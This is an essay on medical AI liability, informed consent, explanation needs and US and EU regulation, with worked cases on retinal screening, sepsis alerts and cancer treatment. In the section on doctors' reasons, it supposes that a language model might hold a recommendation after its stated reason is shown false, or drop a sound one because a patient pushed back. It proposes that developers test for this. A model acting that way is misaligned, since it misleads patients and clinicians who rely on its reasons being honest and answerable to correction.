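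Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, questions whether it is fair to hold the physician liable for an AI's mistake. As Wachter recounts in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), she asked him to imagine a physician who trusts an AI because it was right the last 20 times, and who is sued when it then makes a mistake. Twenty correct outputs in a row are weak evidence, since they rule out only error rates above about 14%. But a physician who sees one case at a time has little other evidence unless someone gives her better figures.

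*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) examines how English law would treat such a doctor. A doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, as long as that opinion stands up to logical scrutiny. The patient must prove that the doctor fell below this standard and that the failure probably caused the harm.

Berz argues that a doctor has no general duty to follow an AI merely because it is more accurate on average. An AI that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor, and a high average can hide poor results for a minority of patients. In her view, a doctor needs to justify rejecting an output only if regulators have approved the tool, a body such as NICE has endorsed it for that use, and the doctor can interpret the output in clinical terms. Evidence that the tool does badly on similar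 patients would then be a good enough reason to reject the output, but general unease would not.

According to Berz, a doctor who follows an endorsed tool is normally acting reasonably, but she may be negligent if she uses it outside its intended scope or ignores clinical evidence against it. She may also have a duty to investigate further if the stakes are grave and the output has no discernible rationale.

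This is fairly reassuring for the endocrinologist with the disputed nodule. If no recognised body has endorsed the tool, she can reject its flag as long as her own reading is sound and she records her reasons. If NICE has endorsed it, she needs to say what about this nodule makes the flag doubtful.

Berz's condition that outputs be interpretable is less convincing, because she suggests that heat maps and lists of weighted features could satisfy it. She thinks a doctor might be liable for failing to investigate when a heat map contradicts the AI's prediction. Since heat maps are a poor guide to whether an output is wrong, a court could blame a doctor for ignoring something close to noise. Berz also suggests showing the doctor how uncertain the model is and whether the patient falls outside the range of its training data, which would be a better basis for a legal duty.

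Berz's analysis also suggests that having a human in the loop might leave an injured patient with nobody who has to pay. If the endocrinologist reasonably follows an endorsed tool that classifies a cancerous nodule as benign, she has not been negligent, so the patient cannot recover damages from her. The developer can reply that a doctor made the decision. Berz mentions no-fault compensation schemes as one possible remedy, although she thinks they would probably need legislation.

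### Who pays when the AI acted alone

*Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* summarises a proposal by Abràmoff and colleagues. They argue that the maker of an autonomous AI should be liable for harm if the clinic used the product properly and for its approved purpose, and that the clinic should be liable for misuse. With assistive AI, the clinician who can evaluate the output would remain liable. *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use in screening* reports that the AMA also recommends that developers of autonomous systems accept liability and carry insurance.

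At least one company has adopted this principle. Digital Diagnostics, which Abràmoff founded, now sells the IDx-DR eye test as LumineticsCore and states in a brochure that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic has bought a malpractice policy that covers its AI and, the company says, holds it to the same legal standard as a doctor. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk", whether or not the AI causes the problem.

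Besides relying on these promises, Utah requires companies in its pilots to carry insurance for AI-related harm or insure themselves, and it bars them from broadly disclaiming liability in their terms of use. Patients keep their ordinary right to sue. Self-insurance is the weak point, because a young company may have no money left after a serious failure.

Nobody knows how well such claims would fare. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI has the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally has, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". *Behind the mask*, an article on AI in ophthalmology, notes that US courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to developers of health care algorithms.

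| | A clinician approved the output | The AI acted alone |
|---|---|---|
| Who would probably answer first | The clinician and her employer | The developer, if the clinic used the AI properly |
| What the patient would have to show | The clinician acted unreasonably | The product was defective, or its care fell below the standard that applies |
| Why the claim might fail | Following an endorsed tool was reasonable | Courts have hardly tested such claims |

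The right-hand column describes proposals and company promises more than settled law. Still, it shows that removing the clinician does not have to make compensation harder to get. If a developer has accepted liability and has the money to pay, the patient may be better off than if she had to prove that a doctor was wrong to trust the same AI. But this division of liability strengthens developers' existing incentive to add a reviewer in name only.

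An opaque model could make either kind of claim hard to prove. Berz argues that courts can partly correct for this by drawing conclusions against a defendant who failed to keep records it had a duty to keep, and that by the same principle a party that uses a black box "may not be permitted to hide inside it". In one English case, an employer had not made the noise assessments the law required, and the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence as a result.

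A record can be useful without explaining the model. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic promises to log every decision point. If the log shows that the woman with the ulcer reported black stools and the system renewed her blood thinner anyway, she has strong evidence that it failed, even if nobody can say why. The log will also show if the system never asked about bleeding.

### What a patient has to know before she agrees

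Under English law, as Berz describes it, a doctor must tell a patient about a treatment's nature, benefits, alternatives and material risks, which are those a reasonable person would consider significant. Even a 1–2% risk of paralysis from an operation counts as material. The doctor must also explain any uncertainty in the diagnosis.

Patients do not need to understand how a model works, but Berz thinks they are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their care, especially if it largely replaces a professional's judgement. Patients should also be told if the system is known to perform worse for a group they belong to.

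Berz is less sure about a group on which nobody has tested the system. This could reward developers for not testing, since they would have no bad results to disclose. But she adds that using an AI on such a group could itself be negligent, which limits the problem. Telling the patient would be simpler. A clinic could tell a patient with dark skin, in one sentence, that there is little evidence on how well its mole-checking AI works for people like her.

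Utah requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with an AI, how it will use their data, how to reach the company and where to complain. Patients must also consent to taking part. The required disclosures do not include how often the AI is wrong. This is a serious omission for an autonomous system, because patients cannot compare the AI with a doctor without knowing its error rate.

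To consent to treatment, a patient needs a justification for it, not a causal account of the model's output. If she is told that her nodule has irregular edges, that about a third of nodules like it are cancers, and that the alternative to a biopsy is another scan in six months, she has reasons she can weigh. A complete list of the calculations that led the model to flag the nodule would not help her choose. She can therefore give informed consent even if the model is opaque, provided that someone, or the AI itself, can give her a justification that is true and complete enough to act on.

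### Certainty, surprise and suspicion

In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that whether an explanation is good depends on what the person asking wants to know. If an adult asks why Jones died, "all men are mortal" is true but useless. They identify three interests a patient may have when asking about a diagnosis involving AI.

| Interest | What the patient might ask | What would answer her |
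|---|---|---|
| Certainty | How sure are you? | The AI's accuracy, and why the doctor did or did not rely on it |
| Surprise | My neighbour has the same symptoms and was told it was something else. Why not me? | Why the evidence favours this diagnosis over the one she expected |
| Suspicion | Is this system biased, or is someone profiting from it? | How developers tested it, who made it, and a way to challenge the result |

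A list of influential features does not fully answer any of these questions. An AI may still have an advantage over a doctor on certainty, since a hospital can measure how often a system is wrong and few doctors know their own error rates. On surprise, Ploug and Holm point out that most medical AI systems do not explicitly compare possible diagnoses, whereas a doctor looks for the one that best explains the symptoms. Their point applies to a typical image classifier but less to newer language models, which can set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses.

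A suspicious patient is the hardest to satisfy, because she may want the power to change the result as well as information about it. Ploug and Holm think she will rarely base her challenge on how the model works, and is more likely to believe that something is wrong in her own case. In their example, a patient learns that the model relies on a test she knows she has never had. A list of the information the AI used about her would help her catch such mistakes, even without an explanation of how the model weighed it.

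An effective challenge may require a second opinion from a person, which takes far less time than reviewing every decision. If an AI makes 12,000 decisions a year and a doctor spends three minutes on each, review takes 600 hours. If patients challenge 3% of the decisions and a doctor spends 15 minutes on each challenge, the work takes 90 hours. But a patient whom the AI has wrongly cleared may see no reason to object, so a right to challenge decisions cannot replace audits.

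### What patients say they would accept

In guidance summarised by epocrates, the American College of Physicians cites data showing that nearly 60% of Americans worry that AI would worsen their relationships with clinicians. The College concludes that autonomous AI should be rare, limited to simple, low-risk decisions, and always able to bring in a clinician.

*Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) reports more detailed views from 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. They were cautiously optimistic, but all had concerns, including bias, poor explanations, loss of autonomy and lower standards of care. They thought regulators had the main responsibility for dealing with these harms. This fits poorly with the idea that only a patient's own doctor can be accountable, although overseeing a technology differs from answering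 for one decision.

Neither result shows whether patients would accept AI acting alone. The 60% figure is about relationships, and Townsend and colleagues gave their participants the example of an emergency triage system whose findings a practitioner approves, changes or rejects. A more useful survey would offer a concrete choice, such as an AI's answer today with a 1% error rate or a doctor's answer in three months with a 2% error rate. People might choose differently for a mole than for chemotherapy.

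### Doctors' reasons can be unreliable too

London argues that the reasons a doctor gives for a decision may not be what led to it. If patients accept such reasons from doctors, it seems inconsistent to reject an AI because nobody can say what produced its output.

Doctors cannot reliably say what caused their decisions either, which is a good reply to a demand that AI do so. But patients can use a stated reason even if it is not the true cause of the decision. Suppose a doctor refuses to renew a patient's blood thinner "because of your ulcer". The patient can answer that the ulcer was her sister's and the records were mixed up. She can ask what would change the doctor's mind and come back when it has happened, or take the reason to another doctor or later to a court. If an AI system returns only "renewal refused", without a reason, she can do none of this.

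This argument applies to machines only when they give no reasons. A language model can also write "because of your ulcer", and the patient can correct that sentence just as easily. But the correction also has to have the right effect. A conscientious doctor whose reason turns out to be false will reconsider or give another reason, and her patient, colleagues and licensing board can criticise her if she does not. A language model might keep its recommendation after its stated reason has been shown to be false, or abandon a sound recommendation because the patient pushed back.

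Developers can test whether a system ignores valid corrections or gives in to invalid objections, even if they don't know how it works. They could give it examples of both and count how often it responds correctly. A system that fails this test could still be accurate enough to screen photographs, but a patient who disputes its decision would need a doctor to consider her objection.

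## How much explanation should each medical use require?

Laws already address how much explanation developers of medical AI owe its users. In the US, developers can use explanation to keep software from being regulated as a medical device, while the EU requires some transparency for most clinical AI.

### The US rule: explain the software or answer to the FDA

In the US, decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it lets a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA gives two examples of programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank drugs for a particular patient. The first, which ranks chemotherapy drugs, shows the oncologist the studies behind the ranking, how strong each one is and which ones best match her patient, so it can qualify for the exemption. The second ranks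 treatments for depression but does not provide the full study reports or identify the best matches, so it is still regulated as a device.

Good performance figures alone do not satisfy the test. In another of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The software still counts as a device because the doctor is not told what information it used from the patient's record, which variables mattered most, or enough about the test data to judge whether the results apply to her patients.

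The developer of a device generally must show the FDA that it is safe and effective, but does not have to explain each output to a clinician. In effect, US law lets a clinician's review replace the FDA's.

The FDA relaxed its reading of the law in January 2026 without first asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compare the new guidance with the 2022 version in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

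| | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives a single recommendation | Device | The FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Software gives a risk score for a disease | Device | The FDA will not enforce the rules for some scores, such as one for future cardiovascular events |
| Description of the method | Detailed | A general summary may be enough, with the most useful information first |
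| Urgent decisions | Device | Still a device |

The FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that time pressure worsens automation bias. It will therefore still oversee a risk score for cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours as a device, while an estimate of the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant can escape enforcement. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has still not defined "time critical", so developers have to guess where the cutoff is between 24 hours and 90 days.

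Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA used to be too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry that risk scores could harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. They are right to worry, because a doctor can know which inputs went into a score and still not know whether the score is right. Language models make the problem worse because they can write a readable basis for almost any recommendation, so software with very unreliable explanations might qualify for the lightest regulation. The FDA partly guards against this by asking for accepted sources and a description of the validation, but physicians who used CORA often gave up correct answers when a citation merely looked good.

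A system that works without a clinician cannot use the exemption, because the statute covers only recommendations to a health professional. The FDA says that software advising patients or their caregivers is a device. This is consistent, since there is no clinician's review to stand in for the regulator's. But device status protects patients only if the FDA enforces it, and the agency signalled that it did not plan to intervene in Utah.

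### The European rules and their postponement

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. That covers most software for diagnosis and treatment. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, including classifying emergency calls and triaging emergency patients.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", any features that help to explain an output. The phrase "where applicable" seems to allow systems whose outputs cannot be explained, as long as they are well documented.

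Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its outputs and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article does not explicitly require a clinician to approve every output, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, could be enough for some uses. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) add in *The EU AI Act* that hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In a survey they cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their duties under the Act.

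Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on systems listed in Annex III, but not on systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. This makes it narrower than the general duty Dennstädt and colleagues describe, which requires hospitals to explain the logic and main factors behind an output to any affected person who asks. A patient could invoke Article 86 after an emergency triage, but probably not over a thyroid tool's flag.

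Most of these rules are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. It did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But it did postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful that a patient could use the right before December 2027.

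Even in 2028, the new duties will not apply to every device. A developer who starts selling an opaque system before the deadline can keep selling the same model until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission can also limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to particular devices if device law already protects patients equally well.

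The European Union justifies the delay partly by the lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), last updated in October 2026, standards bodies had by then published only one, on quality management. There is still no agreement on how transparent a network that reads scans must be. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. Standards writers could use that time to distinguish between medical uses, since the high-risk category includes both a retinal screening test and software that recommends chemotherapy.

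Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Such decisions can use health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards must be in place. People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital might still be subject to the rule if its clinicians approve every output without really considering it.

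### Three ways to set the level

Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, rejects a single standard for explanation and examines four tools. The first analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher, without giving a reason, when it classified a call as a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, and faster, though a larger share of its alerts were false. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers without them.

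Nobody has studied why the dispatchers ignored the tool, but Hildt suggests that the lack of an explanation may have been one reason, along with poor training and false alerts. Seconds matter during these calls, so any explanation would have to be quick to understand. Showing the dispatcher the caller's words "he's sort of snoring" might help, since gasping after a cardiac arrest can sound like snoring. A list of weighted features would probably just delay her.

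Another of Hildt's cases is a study in which three networks graded brain scans for signs of dementia. All three were more than 82% accurate, but a post hoc method highlighted partly different brain regions for each. A doctor who saw the highlighted regions for only one network could easily mistake a peculiarity of that network for a fact about the disease. The remaining cases are a tool for diagnosing attention deficit disorder in adults, which gives reasons based on medical knowledge, and a model that simulates moral decisions. The cases show that the need for explanation varies greatly, but they do not provide a rule for deciding how much explanation a new tool needs.

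Hendrik Kempt and colleagues proposed a more general standard in 2022. They argued that people should compare an AI's explanations with those doctors actually give, not with an ideal account of a diagnosis. Doctors often rely on rules of thumb, and patients accept this. A dermatologist may glance at a mole and say only that it looks harmless, but an oncologist who recommends chemotherapy has to explain much more.

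This is a sensible minimum to tell patients, but the hospitals and regulators that check a model need to know more about it than anyone usually knows about a doctor's thinking. A doctor's blind spot affects her own patients, while a fault in a model can affect patients at every hospital that uses it.

The National Health Service already requires developers and hospitals to keep a hazard log and write a safety case for health software. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), by a nurse and independent researcher, proposes adding explanations to these documents at five points.

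1. When identifying hazards, staff look at which features influence the model most overall.
2. During development, they check explanations of individual outputs against clinical expectations.
3. During clinical evaluation, they test whether clinicians can use the explanations.
4. Before release, they summarise this evidence in the safety case.
5. After release, they watch for changes in the explanations.

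The last step is the most original. If lactate's average contribution to a sepsis model's predictions doubled in a month, staff would have reason to ask whether the laboratory had changed its test, perhaps before any patient was harmed. The second and third steps are weaker. A heat map can match clinical expectations even when the output is wrong, so a safety officer who accepts plausible maps as evidence may approve a faulty system. The scheme is also only a proposal, and its worked example is a simulation.

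### What the level should depend on

These proposals are compatible if each person gets the explanation they can act on. An explanation is worth requiring if it would help someone reject a wrong output, choose between treatments, find a fault in the system or challenge a decision.

| Who | What she has to do | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Choose a treatment or challenge a result | What the result means, the alternatives, how often it is wrong and what information about her it used |
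| Clinician | Act on an output or reject it | Findings she can check, and how often the tool is right in similar cases |
| Auditor | Find faults and have the tool stopped | Error rates by group and machine, logs, and access to the model for tests |
| Regulator | Allow or refuse a use | How the developer built and tested the system, and where it fails |

Medical uses that could cause severe or irreversible harm need stronger evidence that the system works, but not automatically more explanation. If a wrong output could kill someone, an explanation that may misrepresent how the system reached that output is a poor reason for confidence.

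Shortage of time limits what a clinician can use. Whatever she can't examine during an emergency, somebody else has to examine beforehand.

A medical use may also need less explanation if errors show quickly, because staff can detect faults from patients' outcomes instead. For example, if a wrong insulin dose shows in the next morning's glucose reading, staff will soon notice that the system is failing, even if they can't explain its decisions. Inspecting the model in advance may be one of the few ways to find a fault in time when a wrong treatment shows only after five years.

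If a system has been well validated on similar patients, there is less need to justify each output. If it hasn't, a clinician can still treat an output as a suggestion and check the reasons for it, but no explanation makes the system safe to work alone. For example, an eye-screening algorithm that misses half of all cases would still miss half if it explained every result perfectly.

If the right choice depends on what the patient wants, she needs reasons however accurate the system is.

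Retinal screening, sepsis alerts and the choice of a cancer treatment differ on nearly all of these points.

| | Retinal screening | Sepsis alert | Cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrong output | Loss of sight, usually slow | Death, possibly within days | Early death or lasting side effects |
| Time to decide | Weeks | Minutes to hours | Days to weeks |
| When errors show | Often at the next yearly test | Hours to days | Months to years |
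| Validation | Strong for some products | Varies between hospitals | Difficult, because outcomes take years |
| Depends on the patient's values | Rarely | Rarely | Often |

### Retinal screening

A retinal screening system does not need to explain each result or have a clinician review it before it takes effect, but only if the product has done well in a trial, as at least one has, and works with the clinic's own cameras and patients.

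The patient should hear that software read her photographs, what the result means, and roughly how often the software misses diabetic eye disease. She also needs to know that a clear result covers only that disease, that she should return in a year, and whom to call if her sight changes before then. Nobody needs to know how the network works to tell her this.

If the result is positive, the specialist receives the photographs and examines the eye herself. Marks on the suspicious areas would save her some time, but she can reach her own diagnosis without them.

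The auditor needs the most information, because nobody else will look at the patients the software clears. She needs error rates for each camera and patient group, and human grading of a sample of cleared photographs.

A clinic in the EU should probably also ask for explicit consent and offer a human grader to any patient who wants one. It is unclear whether a court would treat a negative result as a decision that significantly affects the patient, but a patient whose disease the software misses could lose her sight.

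### A sepsis alert

A sepsis alert should reach a nurse or doctor at once, without anyone approving it first, but a clinician should examine the patient before treatment starts. The AI can therefore safely do some things alone, such as calling a nurse or requesting another blood pressure reading, but it should not order antibiotics.

The examination is usually worth the delay, as an example with invented numbers shows. Of 100 alerts, 15 are for patients with sepsis and 85 are false. If the AI ordered antibiotics itself, 85 patients would receive them needlessly. A clinician who examines everyone first spares 60 of those 85, misses one patient with sepsis and treats the other 14 slightly later. Suppose the missed case does as much harm as 30 needless courses of antibiotics. The examination then does more good than harm as long as the delay harms each of the 14 patients less than about two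 needless courses would. In a cardiac arrest, waiting for an examination would do more harm than good, because a patient without chest compressions can die within minutes.

The clinician at the bedside needs a very short explanation of an alert, such as "Lactate has doubled since this morning, blood pressure is falling, no temperature recorded." She can see from this what to check, and she might notice a typing error. She should also know how often such alerts are right on her ward. She does not need to know exactly how the model weighted each value, because she can examine the patient, and that check is useful even if the model is a black box.

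The hospital and the regulator need a much fuller explanation before the alert is used. Suppose the model has learned to predict sepsis when a doctor has just ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. It would score well on past records, but many of its alerts would come when doctors already suspected sepsis. Someone inspecting the model's inputs could find this fault quickly, while a nurse answering one alert at a time might never notice it. The hospital also needs to test the alert on its own patients, because Epic's sepsis models performed very differently across hospitals.

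The patient may be too ill to ask for an explanation, but she or her family may later want to know why treatment began late. The hospital can answer from a log that shows when the alert sounded, what data it used and who responded.

### A choice of cancer treatment

Choosing a cancer treatment requires the most explanation of the three, and for now a clinician should review every recommendation together with the patient.

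Suppose a patient can choose between two treatments. With treatment A she can expect to live 26 months, 10 of them with severe side effects. With treatment B she can expect 22 months, 2 of them with severe side effects. Let *u* be how much a month with severe side effects is worth to her compared with an ordinary month, where 1 means just as much and 0 means nothing. Treatment A is then worth 16 + 10*u* ordinary months and treatment B is worth 20 + 2*u*. A is better only if

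16 + 10*u* > 20 + 2*u*, that is, if *u* > 0.5

Software that ranks treatments by survival would put A first for everyone. That ranking is wrong for a patient whose *u* is 0.3, even if all the software's predictions are correct.

The patient therefore needs to know what the software tried to maximise, and how much time and what side effects each option would probably give her. The oncologist needs to know which facts about the patient the software used, which studies support each option and how closely their participants resemble her patient. The FDA's exempt chemotherapy program provides much of this information. An auditor needs to examine the ranking to check, for example, that it does not favour an expensive drug or assume that older patients always want gentler treatment.

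An AI could also ask the patient how she weighs the side effects and recalculate the ranking. The stronger reasons to keep the oncologist are that mistakes may stay hidden for years and be impossible to undo, and that a patient often has other illnesses that kept people like her out of the trials. These reasons would be weaker if later studies showed that patients did as well or better when the AI advised them without an oncologist.

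### When the riskiest uses are the hardest to explain

Requiring more explanation for riskier uses can backfire. The most serious decisions often involve complicated data, such as tissue samples, genes and years of notes, and black-box models may well have their biggest advantage over readable ones there. Such a rule could then ban AI from the decisions where it would help patients most, while still allowing it in the least important ones.

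This is a good objection to any rule that requires clinicians to know more about a model's workings the more harm it could do, but the factors above do not lead to such a rule. Sepsis is deadlier than diabetic eye disease, but the nurse still needs only a sentence or two of explanation. The greater danger calls for more testing before the alert goes live. The FDA treats urgent software in much the same way, by regulating a sepsis alert as a device.

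In cancer care, a hospital can often separate a prediction that nobody can explain from the treatment decision, which somebody must explain. Suppose a network examines a tissue sample and predicts that a tumour has a 70% chance of shrinking with a certain drug. Nobody may be able to say what the network detected. But if the drug shrank tumours in about 70% of similar patients with such predictions, the oncologist can use the figure like any other laboratory result. She and the patient can then weigh it against the side effects, and both can understand the reasoning in that part of the decision.

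The separation fails if a black box recommends a treatment directly and nobody can break the recommendation down. Suppose that in a large trial, 60 of every 100 patients were alive after five years when the AI chose their treatment, compared with 55 when oncologists chose. If oncologists refused to offer the AI's choice because nobody could explain it, about five more patients in every 100 would die within five years. An oncologist should instead tell the patient the survival and side effects in both groups, check that the recommended drug is safe for that patient, and let the patient decide. The trial results are a good reason to accept the recommendation, even though they don't explain why the AI made it.

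For a rare cancer, an AI's recommendations may have neither an explanation nor a trial to support them. A trial would need about 3,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 55% and 60%. If 200 people a year develop the cancer, enrolling that many would take 15 years even if everyone joined, and the AI would be obsolete by then. Until better evidence exists, the AI should only suggest options that an oncologist can justify without relying on it. If the AI is better than the oncologists, some patients will die because of this rule, and nobody will be able to tell how many.
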